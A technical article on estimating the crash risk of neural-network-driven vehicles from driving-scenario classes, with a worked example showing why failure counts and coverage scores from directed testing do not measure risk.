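# Estimating the Risk of Neural-Network-Driven Vehicles from the Characteristics of Driving Scenarios

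## Scenarios, safety violations and risk: the basic quantities

Scenario-based risk estimation predicts how much harm an automated vehicle will do on the road. Engineers divide driving into kinds of situation, such as a car braking ahead or a pedestrian crossing at night. For each kind, they estimate how often the vehicle will meet it, how likely the vehicle is to fail when it does, and how bad the consequences would be. They multiply these three numbers for each kind of situation, then add up the results to get the risk.

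Crashes are rare, so estimating risk by counting them requires a great deal of driving. In *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021) judge that test drives alone would take millions of kilometres, which they consider infeasible in practice. A single crash rate would also hide how failure rates differ between situations. This matters for vehicles that rely on deep neural networks (DNNs), which are functions with many layers that learn their behaviour from training data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a vehicle can get through hundreds of thousands of ordinary encounters and still fail often in a few kinds of situation.

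### How a neural network drives a car

A driving system consists of all the sensors, software and learned components that drive the vehicle. The older, modular design divides the work among separate programs that run in sequence. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes their usual order. A perception module uses sensor data to detect and classify objects and to estimate the positions and speeds of other road users. A prediction module forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. A planning module uses those forecasts to produce a trajectory, which is a path with its timing, and a control layer turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

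DNNs are most common in perception. The network that Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, analyse receives camera images and sends the planner a list of detected objects, or a map that labels the regions of the image. If a pedestrian is missing from that list, the planner computes a trajectory for an empty road. Even a correct list leaves a lot out: a typical detector outputs a box and a class label for each object and drops the surrounding context, as Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that developers may tune perception to detection scores that have only a weak connection with good planning. (A missed car parked two streets away and a missed child at the kerb could cost the same on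 such a score.)

The end-to-end design replaces the chain with one network that runs from sensor data to a trajectory, or directly to the controls. Kapse describes an early example, a road-following network from 1989 called ALVINN. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 units, a laser range image of 8 by 32 and one feedback unit. These fed 29 hidden units, which led to 46 outputs that indicated how sharply to turn. Current systems are rarely that simple. Guan and colleagues point out that many of them keep internal representations of objects, lanes and occupied space, and that "end-to-end" now mostly means that developers train all of these together to improve the final plan.

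Many end-to-end networks learn by imitating human drivers. When such a network drifts slightly from what a human would have done, it reaches positions that are rare in its training data, where its next output is likely to be worse. Small errors then compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. A test that checks one camera frame at a time can therefore miss a failure that takes several seconds to build up.

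Engineers cannot easily predict how a neural network will drive by inspecting its code. With a hand-written rule, such as "brake when the gap falls below two seconds", they can tell what the car will do at 1.9 seconds. In ALVINN, if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the corresponding information is spread over about 36,600 numerical weights, and no single weight represents a curve or a shadow. Modern networks are far larger. Pavlitska and colleagues list five limitations of DNNs: opaque internal representations, poor generalisation beyond the training data, heavy demand for computing power, confident outputs that violate common sense (such as cars floating in mid-air), and sensitivity to small disturbances of the input. Better data can often fix faults caused by biased or badly labelled data. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, other faults come from the statistical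 nature of the technology and are harder to remove.

Engineers can often trace a modular system's crash to one module, but the design does not let them predict how often that module will fail on a dark road. For either design, the practical approach is to test the system in specific situations and observe what it does, which requires describing those situations precisely.

### Scenes, scenarios and levels of description

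The standard vocabulary comes from a 2015 paper by Ulbrich and colleagues. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) adopts its definitions. A scene is "a snapshot of the environment including the scenery and dynamic elements", along with the actors and the relations between them. A scenario is how events develop over time through a sequence of scenes. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, 2023) treats a whole drive as a continuous run of scenarios, some of which overlap.

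A scenario attribute is any describable feature of a scenario, such as the light, the rain, the type of road or a pedestrian's walking speed. For a cut-in, where another car changes lane into the space ahead, Op den Camp and colleagues use the automated vehicle's speed, the other car's relative speed and average sideways speed, the distance between the two, and that distance expressed as seconds of travel. Choosing which attributes to include is a separate problem. All the scenarios that share chosen attribute values or ranges form a scenario class.

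The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developers designed the driving system to work, typically a mapped area plus limits on factors such as weather. It bounds the scenarios to consider. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) treats the ODD as a scenario space, so a scenario class is a region inside it.

People describe scenarios at different levels of detail, and Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, gave the levels their names. A functional scenario is in words: where a motorway with two lanes curves, a car is driving behind a truck in the right-hand lane. A logical scenario turns the words into parameters with ranges. The lanes get a range of widths, the curve a range of radii and the vehicles a range of positions along the lane, with the condition that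 the truck's position is ahead of the car's. It may also include a probability distribution for each range. A concrete scenario picks one value for everything, for instance a lane 3.5 metres wide, a radius of 600 metres and a truck 40 metres ahead. One logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, and only the concrete ones can go into a simulator or onto a test track. (Later authors insert an "abstract" level between words and ranges, in which formal constraints describe how the actors relate to each other.)

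Neurohr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of "concrete" scenario. An attribute-level concrete scenario fixes the starting conditions before anything runs, while a trajectory-level one records the full course of events afterwards. A trajectory-level description includes the driving system's reaction and therefore whether a collision occurred, so there is no point in estimating the probability of a collision from it. Risk estimation therefore has to use attributes that an engineer can state without knowing what the system did.

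The probability of a collision within a scenario class comes mainly from the variety of concrete scenarios the class covers. "Pedestrian crosses at night" includes dark coats and pale ones, wet roads and dry, and the system fails in some of these scenarios and not in others. Randomness within a run, such as sensor noise, also contributes, so de Gelder and colleagues treat the outcome of a simulation as random. If the starting conditions were exact and every actor, including the driving system, followed a deterministic model, a concrete scenario would have only one possible course of events, which would either end in a collision or not.

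Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write this down for the ODD as a whole. Let $I(x)$ equal 1 if the system fails in concrete scenario $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $Op(x)$ be the operational distribution, the relative frequency of scenarios in actual use. Their probability of failure per scenario is the integral of $I(x)\,Op(x)$ over the ODD. Restricting the same calculation to one class $c$ gives the conditional violation probability:

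$$p_c = \frac{\int_c I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx}{\int_c Op(x)\,dx}$$

$p_c$ is the share of encounters in the class that end in a safety violation, with each concrete scenario weighted by how often it occurs. If two out of every 10,000 night crossings end in a collision over the long run, $p_c$ is 0.0002. This value applies to one fixed version of the driving system.

A safety violation is an outcome, such as a collision or a gap below a set minimum, that breaks a stated safety condition. A violation probability means little without that condition. "Failure" also needs a definition, because Zhao and colleagues use it for a crash, a fatality, a near-miss or a human taking over, depending on what the assessor cares about, and these events have very different probabilities.

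### The risk formula

ISO 26262, the main standard for failures of vehicle electronics, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Its companion, ISO 21448, covers systems that are unsafe even when they work as designed, and uses the same definition. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) traced the definitions in ISO 21448 back through one another and found that several depend on "hazardous behaviour", a term that neither standard defines. They instead start from harm and define the other terms from it. Starting from an observable violation and the harm that follows also avoids this problem.

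For scenario classes $c$ that do not overlap, the formula is

$$R = \sum_c e_c \, p_c \, \ell_c$$

where $e_c$ is exposure, $p_c$ the conditional violation probability and $\ell_c$ the loss. Exposure is how often the vehicle meets the class per hour or kilometre of driving. Loss is the harm to expect from one violation in that class, in a stated unit (serious injuries here, though there are other ways of measuring harm). The units are a useful check: encounters per hour, times violations per encounter, times injuries per violation, leaves injuries per hour.

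Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, state the same product in words and integrate it over every scenario in the ODD. They offer it as a way to fill in the United Nations framework for assessing automated vehicles, which prescribes scenario-based tests but doesn't supply the methods. De Gelder and colleagues define the risk of a class as the expected number of encounters per hour times the probability of an injury per encounter. This product has two factors instead of the three in the formula above, because the second combines violation and loss. The two versions agree as long as $\ell_c$ is averaged over the violations that occur, not over all encounters, most of which harm nobody.

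*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) allows exposure to be either a rate of occurrence or a share of driving time, but only the rate can be used with a violation probability per encounter. If a scenario class takes up 1% of driving time and each encounter lasts ten seconds, the vehicle spends 36 seconds of every hour in that class, so it has 3.6 encounters per hour. Using 0.01 in the formula instead of 3.6 would understate the risk by a factor of 360.

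When two classes of scenarios overlap, as "rain" and "night" do, adding their risks counts the shared scenarios twice. De Gelder and colleagues show that the sum is then an upper bound on the total risk, and that it is exact only when the classes are disjoint. Gaps between classes make the total too low, because a situation that belongs to no class adds nothing to it, however dangerous it is.

ISO 26262 uses a coarser procedure. Experts give each hazardous event points for exposure, severity and controllability (how hard it is for the people involved to avert the harm), and the sum determines which of five levels of stringency applies. De Gelder and colleagues observe that one point stands for roughly a factor of ten, so adding points amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. They object that the points depend on who awards them and that only large changes in risk change the level.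 In their numerical version, controllability is the fraction of the harm that remains when a human backup can step in. For a vehicle with no human backup, it equals one, so it does not affect the risk estimate.

### A worked example

We use the example below throughout, and all its numbers are invented. Here, a violation is a collision, loss is the expected number of serious injuries per collision, and exposure is the number of encounters per million driving hours. Class C excludes pedestrians who step out from behind a parked van, because they belong to class D.

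| Class | Encounters | Violation probability | Collisions | Loss | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lead vehicle brakes, day | 2,000,000 | 0.000001 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| B: pedestrian crosses, day | 400,000 | 0.00001 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C: pedestrian crosses, night | 50,000 | 0.0002 | 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| D: pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, night | 200 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
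| Total | 2,450,200 | | 18 | | 2.32 |

For class C, 50,000 × 0.0002 = 10 collisions, and 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 serious injuries. The four classes together come to 2.32 serious injuries per million driving hours. A real ODD would need many more classes.

The vehicle encounters class A most often, twice an hour. Class D is the most likely to end in a collision, which happens in one encounter in a hundred, but the vehicle encounters it only once in 5,000 hours. Class C is the riskiest, though it is neither the most frequent nor the most likely to end in a collision. It accounts for 2% of the encounters and 65% of the expected injuries, because it is 250 times as frequent as D and its violation probability is 200 times that of A.

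The average over all four classes is 18 collisions in 2,450,200 encounters, or about seven per million. If these classes made up the entire ODD, this would be Zhao and colleagues' probability of failure per scenario. The average does not show that the collision rate in class D is more than a thousand times higher.

Counting collisions alone would also be misleading. Classes A and D have two each, but a collision in D does twenty times as much harm, so D carries twenty times the risk. Classes B and D both result in 0.4 injuries, but B involves many encounters that nearly always go well, while D involves a few that often do not.

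Class A contributes less than 1% of the risk, but it should stay in the assessment because that share was calculated for this version of this system. Op den Camp and colleagues call it a common misconception that only critical situations need assessing, because a situation that is routine for one design can be critical for another. If a new version of the network raised class A's violation probability to 0.0001, class A would produce 200 collisions and 2 serious injuries per million hours, and would contribute more risk than class C.

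A new version of the driving system changes the probability column first, while a move to another city changes the encounters column. The columns are not entirely separate, however. Putze and colleagues object to de Gelder's method because exposure depends on the driving system. The objection is fair, because a car that keeps a long gap to the vehicle ahead will probably have more drivers cutting in front of it.

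## Why finding failures does not measure risk

The worked example started from known violation probabilities. For a real vehicle, engineers have to estimate these probabilities from tests, but they run many of their tests to find and repair failures. The results of such tests are easy to misread as a measure of the vehicle's safety.

Software testing has two main goals, as Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) explain in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*. Directed testing, which they call debug testing, looks for defects so that developers can remove them. Operational testing assesses how reliable the system already is. In practice the two differ in how testers pick the test cases. Testers draw operational test cases at random from the operational distribution. For directed testing, they pick cases that they expect to cause a failure or that satisfy a coverage criterion,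 according to *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Strigini and Pizza, 1998).

In operational testing, a fleet might drive ordinary routes and log whatever happens, whereas in directed testing a team might repeatedly script a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, varying the timing. Zhao and colleagues consider scenario-based testing, as developers usually practise it, closer to directed testing. They add that it can still yield a reliability estimate if the testers know how often each kind of scenario occurs.

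### What a count of failures leaves out

The argument against using failure counts as a measure of risk has four premises:

1. The risk in a scenario class depends on its exposure and loss as well as its violation probability.
2. In directed testing, testers choose scenarios because they might cause a failure, whether or not those scenarios are common on the road.
3. The number of failures they find therefore depends on where they looked and how long they searched, as well as on the driving system.
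4. A bare count does not include the exposure or the loss of the classes in which the failures occurred.

Two vehicles with the same number of known failures can therefore have very different risks, and a vehicle with more known failures may be safer than one with fewer. Testers could look up the exposure and loss for each failure afterwards, but they would still need the violation probability of each class. To get that, they would have to know how they sampled all the tests, including those that passed. The failure count would then be only one input to an estimate of risk.

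Suppose that a team runs 1,000 simulated encounters in each class of the worked example, drawn at random within the class.

| Class | Expected collisions in 1,000 tests | Share of collisions found | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lead vehicle brakes, day | 0.001 | 0.01% | 1% |
| B: pedestrian crosses, day | 0.01 | 0.1% | 17% |
| C: pedestrian crosses, night | 0.2 | 2% | 65% |
| D: pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, night | 10 | 98% | 17% |

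The team would find about ten collisions, nearly all of them in class D. It would have a four-in-five chance of seeing none in class C, which accounts for most of the risk. Removing every class D failure would cut the risk by 17%, from 2.32 to 1.92 serious injuries per million hours, whereas removing every class C failure would cut it by 65%. If the team removed only the class D failures, repeating the same tests would probably produce no collisions.

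Software engineers have known about this mismatch for decades. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1980 study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing one five-year bug would prevent as many failures as repairing a thousand 5,000-year bugs.

Raw counts also have more mundane problems, and *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects several examples. A test generator called DoppelTest produced 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only four of those accidents were distinct, and the rest repeated them with changes to objects that had no bearing on how the car should drive. Another tool, AV-Fuzzer, reported 192 accidents, 151 of them caused by other vehicles. Li and colleagues object that it is unfair to fail an autopilot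 for a crash it could not have avoided. A risk estimate still has to include such crashes, since people get hurt whoever is to blame, but it also needs a figure for how often real drivers behave like the scripted ones, and that figure is missing.

### Foresee: a search for failures

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool whose results show how much a failure count depends on the search. Foresee is based on the idea that a simulated drive without a collision may still contain a near miss that a small change could turn into a crash. It forecasts the paths of the vehicles and pedestrians in a completed drive and ranks the moments at which one of them came closest to hitting the self-driving car. It cuts a clip of six or ten seconds around each top-ranked moment. Then it makes and runs four altered versions of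 each clip, changing either the nearest road user's model (for example, swapping one car for another that accelerates differently) or its steering.

The main experiments used 120 routes in one town of the CARLA driving simulator and two end-to-end autopilots, InterFuser and Transfuser. InterFuser broke a rule or crashed on 17 of the unaltered routes, so Naziri and Stocco kept only the other 103. In the best setting, with ten-second clips and up to four moments per route, Foresee produced an average of 94 collisions from 274 moments. Naziri and Stocco report this as a failure rate of 34%, but each moment led to several tests, so the rate per test was about 8.4% (94 collisions in 1,116 tests).

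Neither percentage is the probability that InterFuser will crash in an ordinary encounter, even within that simulated town. The tests covered only moments that were already close to going wrong. The steering changes were random values within the simulator's limits, and nobody knows how often real drivers would make them. Both choices probably raise the percentages, while excluding the 17 routes on which InterFuser had already failed lowers them.

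Naziri and Stocco also replaced Foresee's ranking with other ways of choosing moments, keeping the same autopilot, routes and kinds of alteration. Random choice led to 33 collisions, and SelfOracle, which uses a neural network to flag unfamiliar camera images, led to 65. The autopilot, InterFuser, was equally safe in all three experiments, but the best search found nearly three times as many collisions as the worst.

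Foresee is good at finding failures. Treating every second of every drive as a candidate moment exposed 233 collisions, but only 3.5 per hour of running time, compared with 14.6 for Foresee. Naziri and Stocco also combined Foresee with DriveFuzz, an existing tool that alters whole scenarios. Over two rounds with InterFuser, DriveFuzz found 33 failures, and Foresee found another 31 in routes where DriveFuzz had found none. A route where one search finds no failures may therefore still contain failures that a different search would find.

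### What a coverage score leaves out

Testers often use a coverage criterion to decide when to stop testing. They list what the tests should exercise, and the coverage score is the share of that list exercised so far. For an ordinary program, the list might contain its instructions or branches. For a driving system, it might contain road layouts or combinations of attribute ranges, such as "rain, night, 30 to 50 km/h".

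Such a list helps testers notice what they have missed. Li and colleagues point out that CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so a tester who picks routes at random could easily miss both. But a coverage score doesn't account for exposure or violation probability. In the worked example, the vehicle reaches 100% coverage by passing one test in each of the four classes, which it has a 99.0% chance of doing. If the violation probability in class C were ten times higher, the risk would rise from 2.32 to 15.82 serious injuries per million hours, but the chance of reaching full coverage would fall only to 98.8%.

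Finer classes would reduce this problem but not remove it. Someone has to decide where to divide a continuous attribute such as speed into classes, and the score depends on where the divisions fall. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the remaining risk is unknown even at full coverage.

Coverage also depends on an assumption about repeatability. If a car passes a test that starts at 30 m/s, testers would like to infer that it would also pass a test starting from any state it went through on the way, such as when it had slowed to 27.5 m/s. Li and colleagues call this property determinacy. Of the eight open autopilots they checked, seven lacked it when braking and all eight lacked it when accelerating. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started a test at 27.5 m/s than when it slowed to that speed while braking from 30 m/s. At that speed, a car travels 26 metres in about one second,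 so a delay in applying the brakes might explain much of the gap. If so, speed and position do not fully describe the starting state, and two tests that look identical on the coverage list can differ.

### A model of testing and repair

Frankl and colleagues proposed judging a testing method by the reliability of the system after testing and repair, rather than by the number of failures found. Zhao and colleagues adapt a simple version of the Frankl model to driving and measure reliability by the probability of failure per scenario, $\theta$.

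Suppose that all of a vehicle's failures come from one failure region, a set of concrete scenarios in which it always fails. A scenario drawn at random from the operational distribution falls in this region with probability $q$, so $\theta = q$ before testing. One random test misses the region with probability $1-q$, and $t$ independent tests all miss it with probability $(1-q)^t$. If they all miss, the vehicle goes on the road unchanged. If at least one hits, the developers remove the region and $\theta$ falls to zero. The expected probability of failure after random testing is therefore

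$$E[\theta] = q\,(1-q)^t + 0\cdot\left[1-(1-q)^t\right] = q\,(1-q)^t$$

Now suppose that testers divide the same $t$ tests among $n$ classes, with $t_i$ tests in class $i$, and that each of these has a probability $d_i$ of hitting the failure region. The chance that every test misses is the product of the separate chances, which gives

$$E[\theta] = q\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-d_i)^{t_i}$$

Whether dividing the tests is better depends on where the failure region lies. Zhao and colleagues work through two cases.

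In one case the region is spread evenly over all the classes, for example if the cameras misread a certain kind of glare wherever it occurs. Every test then has the same chance $d$ of hitting the region, and the expected value becomes $q(1-d)^t$. Dividing the tests is better only if $d$ is greater than $q$, that is, if the testers' scenarios trigger the fault more often than ordinary driving does. But if the fault comes from dirty lenses and the simulator always renders clean ones, $d$ is zero and no number of simulated tests will reveal the fault.

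In the other case the region lies inside a single class, which makes up a share $w$ of all encounters. Assume that the testers give each class $t/n$ tests and draw scenarios at random within it, so that each test in that class hits the region with probability $d$. Random testing can expect about $twd$ hits and divided testing about $td/n$. Divided testing is therefore better when the class is rarer than $1/n$, and random testing is better when the class is well above that share. (Zhao and colleagues name the wrong winner in their last sentence on the common class, but their algebra gives this result.)

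The worked example has four classes, so the threshold is 25% of encounters. Class D makes up 0.008% of encounters and class A makes up 82%, but each accounts for two collisions per million hours, so $q$ is about 0.8 in a million for either one. If the vehicle's only failure region is in one of these two classes, a million random tests have a 56% chance of finding it. Running 250,000 tests in each of the four classes instead would almost certainly find the region if it were in class D, but would have only a 22% chance if it were in class A.

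Because the model does not include loss, it assigns the same value to removing either region, even though the collisions in class D do twenty times as much harm.

Random testing has the advantage of limiting the expected probability of failure from the region, wherever the region lies. The expression $q(1-q)^t$ is small when $q$ is tiny, because the fault rarely causes a failure, and when $q$ is large, because the tests almost certainly find it. Its maximum is about $0.37/t$, so after a million random tests with perfect repair, the expected probability of failure from the region is below 0.4 in a million, whatever $q$ was at the start. Directed testing has no such limit, because if no test falls in the region, every relevant $d_i$ is zero and the probability of failure stays at $q$ however many tests are run.

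### What neural networks change

The zero in the derivation depends on the assumption that a fix removes the failure region completely and creates no new one. This assumption is often reasonable for a hand-written program. If a programmer typed "greater than" where the rule needed "less than", correcting the line removes that failure, and anyone can read the rest of the code to see what else uses that line.

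Developers usually respond to a DNN's failure by retraining the network, because it has no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining may shrink the failure region without eliminating it. It may also create another region elsewhere, because it adjusts weights that the network uses in situations unrelated to the failure. If the probability of failure is $q$ before the attempted repair and $q'$ after it, finding the fault helps only when $q'$ is smaller than $q$.

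In the worked example, suppose that retraining removes every failure in class D and prevents 0.4 serious injuries per million hours. If retraining also raises the violation probability for daytime crossings in class B from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, it adds the same number of injuries, and the overall risk does not change. A thousand tests in class B would almost certainly fail to detect this increase.

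DNNs also cast doubt on the common shortcut of testing only the hardest cases and assuming that a system that passes them will pass easier ones. The assumption can be safe for a hand-written braking rule, because a car that stops in time for an obstacle 30 metres away should also stop for one at 50 metres. Li and colleagues tested this assumption on the same eight autopilots, of which four were modular (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) and four were end-to-end (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive).

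Li and colleagues needed a definition of "easier" that did not depend on anyone's opinion. In their tests, the car had to merge, change lane or cross an intersection without having priority. Another vehicle approached the crossing point at the speed limit, and a stationary vehicle stood in the car's path beyond it. They used each autopilot's measured acceleration and braking to calculate the minimum distance for each of these vehicles at which the car could safely go first. For example, if the car needs 3 seconds to reach the crossing point and the speed limit on the main road is 15 m/s, the approaching vehicle must be at least 45 metres away. Increasing either distance makes the case easier, because every manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe and new ones may become possible.

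Five of the eight autopilots passed a harder case but failed an easier one. All four end-to-end systems did so, each in one or two of the four traffic situations, and these failures made up between 1.7% and 7.3% of the tests in those situations. Among the modular systems, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. With four systems of each type, this only weakly suggests that end-to-end networks are worse in this respect. Some of these failures could also be due to chance, if an autopilot does not behave identically on every run.

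Difficulty still matters, because the autopilots failed far more often near the boundary where going first only just becomes safe. Testing there finds failures quickly. Where Li and colleagues recorded such failures, the rate ranged from 0.8% of tests for Apollo at a merge to 71.5% for Transfuser at intersections with yield signs.

For risk, however, the easier cases can matter more, because the vehicle may meet them more often. If they were fifty times as common as the boundary cases, a 2% failure rate among them would cause more failures than a 70% rate at the boundary. (Li and colleagues chose their test points to map the boundary, so their percentages are not operational probabilities either.)

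### What software engineers already estimate

These ideas are not new to people who work on software reliability. The model above comes from that field, and so does the operational distribution, which is called the "operational profile" there. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, describe finding bugs as the obvious role of testing and evaluating reliability as a less obvious one. The contrast in this section is therefore with directed testing, not with software testing as a whole.

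Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, had already applied reliability methods to automated vehicles. They divide the operational profile into classes and estimate a probability of failure for each, even when every test has passed. After $t$ passed tests, their estimate is

$$\frac{1}{t+2}$$

They put this estimate into what is essentially the risk formula of the worked example. The estimate is cautious when there is little evidence. A class with no tests gets a failure probability of one half, whereas a coverage score would show an empty cell. A class with 998 passes gets one in a thousand. For daytime crossings in class B, that probability would give 40 serious injuries per million hours, a hundred times the true figure of 0.4, so the testers would know they needed many more tests there.

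Haensel and colleagues tested only the control layer, not a DNN. But their calculation uses only test outcomes, not the code, so in principle it also applies to a neural network. It works only if the test scenarios represent each class as the vehicle will meet it, or if the testers know how far they favoured dangerous cases and can correct for that. The passes also have to come from the version that will go on the road.

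Directed testing is still necessary. In the worked example, a fleet would drive an average of 500,000 hours per class D collision, whereas a simulation aimed at class D would produce one in about a hundred runs. A single reproducible failure also refutes a claim that the vehicle never fails in a certain situation.

Examining failures can reveal their causes, which a probability alone cannot. When Naziri and Stocco ran Foresee on Apollo, most crashes were into walls, poles and other fixed objects. They traced these to a sequence of events that developers can act on: a nearby vehicle moved into Apollo's lane, the planner produced a sharp avoiding path, and the controller began to swing the car from side to side until it left its lane.

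The failures can also suggest which scenario attributes a risk estimate should include. Naziri and Stocco tried to predict which of InterFuser's close interactions would end in a collision when altered, using the smallest time to collision, the relative distance and the relative speed. In four of the five groups of scenarios, their classifiers identified between 64% and 86% of the interactions that led to failure, but in the fifth only 31%. Only 12% to 41% of the interactions they flagged led to a collision. The failures usually came from combinations of moderate values rather than one extreme value, such as a very short distance, and the three attributes were not enough to separate them reliably from the safe cases.

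## Choosing scenario attributes and defining a violation

An estimate of a conditional violation probability depends on which attributes describe the scenario and which outcomes count as violations, a difficulty Naziri and Stocco faced with their three attributes. Engineers have to choose the attributes and define a violation before they run the tests.

### What attributes have to do

Engineers need to be able to measure each attribute both in tests and on the road. Tests supply a scenario class's violation probability and road data supply its exposure, so engineers can meaningfully multiply the two only if both describe the same class. A pedestrian's intention to cross fails this requirement because engineers can set it in a simulation but can't observe it in a fleet's camera recordings. They would have to use walking speed and direction instead.

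Attributes should also separate scenarios with different violation probabilities. Dividing night crossings by the colour of nearby parked cars would double the number of classes to test, but the violation probability would probably not differ between them.

Finally, the remaining differences between scenarios in a class should have little effect on the failure probability. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), which estimates the reliability of learned components from field data, makes this assumption explicitly. It divides the ODD into "situations" by combining conditions such as rain, wind and time of day, and treats the failure probability within each situation as approximately constant.

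Class B of the worked example, daytime crossings, shows what happens if that assumption is wrong. It has 400,000 encounters and four collisions per million hours. Suppose the sun is low and shines into the camera in 1% of those encounters, and 3.2 of the four collisions happen then. The violation probability is 0.0008 with low sun and about 0.000002 without it. The class average of 0.00001 and the resulting risk are still correct as long as low sun occurs in 1% of encounters. In a city where the share is 5%, the true average would be about 0.00004, four times the old estimate. A simulator that always put the sun overhead would give about a fifth of the true average even where the share is 1%.

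Engineers may not know which class an encounter on the road belonged to, so Herd and colleagues split the evidence between the classes. If there is a 70% chance that it was raining, a failure adds 0.7 to the count for rain and 0.3 to the count for dry weather. This keeps uncertain data usable, but some failures that happened in rain are partly counted as dry, so the two estimates tend to be closer together than the true probabilities.

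### Lists drawn up by experts

Most attributes come from lists drawn up by experts. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes one such list, the PEGASUS project's six-layer model, which ranges from road geometry to weather. ODD taxonomies serve a similar purpose. The attributes have names people understand, and many are easy to set in a simulator and to look up for a real drive.

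Combining attributes can produce more classes than the data covers. Three yes-or-no attributes give eight classes, and ten give 1,024. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) builds its classes from a tree of named features. Its 113,767 driving segments covered more than 90% of the classes in a version of the tree restricted to pedestrians, but only 26% of those in the full tree. Overtaking occurred in 0.25% of the segments, so there were only about 280 examples across all the classes that involve it.

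Perhaps for this reason, as Mühlenstädt and Bause note, coverage analyses usually count attributes one at a time, or two or three together. That can hide a dangerous combination. Suppose that 10% of crossings happen on wet roads and, independently, 10% happen at night, and that the violation probability is 0.001 on a wet road at night and 0.0001 in every other combination. The average for wet roads is then 0.00019, which looks like a mild effect and is about a fifth of the probability on wet roads at night.

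### Scene graphs

A scene graph describes a moment of driving as a network of objects and relations. The nodes are objects such as cars, pedestrians and lanes, and the edges carry labels such as "is in" or "in front of". Toledo (2025), in *SD4AS*, a doctoral dissertation, uses these graphs in a method called S3C, which sorts images into classes without a hand-made list of combinations:

1. A program converts each image into a scene graph centred on the vehicle.
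2. An abstraction step discards detail. It might rename "car 0" and "car 7" as "car", for instance, or merge short pieces of road into whole lanes.
3. S3C puts two images in the same equivalence class if their simplified graphs are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same nodes, edges and labels. To avoid comparing every pair, it first sorts the graphs by simple counts, such as the number of objects of each kind, and compares only those that match.
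4. It then checks which classes the training data contain.

Photographs of different streets belong to the same class if, for example, each shows one car directly ahead in the same lane at a similar distance. For short sequences, S3C labels each frame with its class and groups frames whose recent labels match.

Toledo tested S3C on 46,006 images from the CARLA simulator. He trained a network on 80% of them to predict a steering angle from a single image, and counted a failure when the predicted angle differed by more than 5° from the angle chosen by CARLA's autopilot. The network failed on 17 of the 36,809 training images and 362 of the 9,197 test images.

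He then asked how many of the new failures lay in classes that were absent from training. A new failure is a failed test image whose class contains no failed training image. The measure is the share of these whose class contains no training image at all. Four of the five levels of detail he tried gave these results:

| What the graph keeps | Classes | Images per class | New failures in classes absent from training |
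|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 305 | 150.8 | 2.9% |
| Objects and their relations | 8,821 | 5.2 | 47% |
| Objects, relations and lanes | 9,532 | 4.8 | 38% |
| Objects and detailed road segments | 22,987 | 2.0 | 63% |

The measure tends to rise with the number of classes, and reaches 100% if every image is its own class. Toledo therefore compared S3C with a random grouping into the same number of classes, and S3C did better at every level of detail. A higher percentage also does not always mean more failures in absent classes. Adding lanes to the relations lowered the percentage from 47% (100 of 215 new failures) to 38% (101 of 263), although the number of failures in absent classes rose by one.

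The other 162 of those 263 failures are more informative for risk estimation. Each belonged to a class in which the network had steered correctly on every training image, so the same graph described both successes and failures. This is partly because the network had already learned from the training images, and a fairer comparison would use only new ones. But the graphs also omitted light and weather, and at this level of detail they did not record how sharply the road curved, which matters for steering. The detailed road segments did include curvature, which may have contributed to their higher score.

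Describing scenarios in more detail leaves less data for each class. When classes were defined by objects, relations and lanes, a quarter of all images fell into one class, an empty single-lane road, while two-thirds of the classes contained only one image. One image cannot establish a failure probability, so an estimate for such a class has to use data from similar classes, which requires fitting probabilities to scenario attributes.

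Toledo also used a decision tree to find what the failures had in common. The tree's inputs were 484 counts, one for each combination of four kinds of object, 11 lanes and 11 relations. It identified 68 of the 72 failure classes that were absent from training. One branch, which led to eight failures, required fewer than three cars in the nearest opposing lane, a truck close by in the next lane to the right, a car to the left within the vehicle's own lane, and a car directly ahead two lanes to the right.

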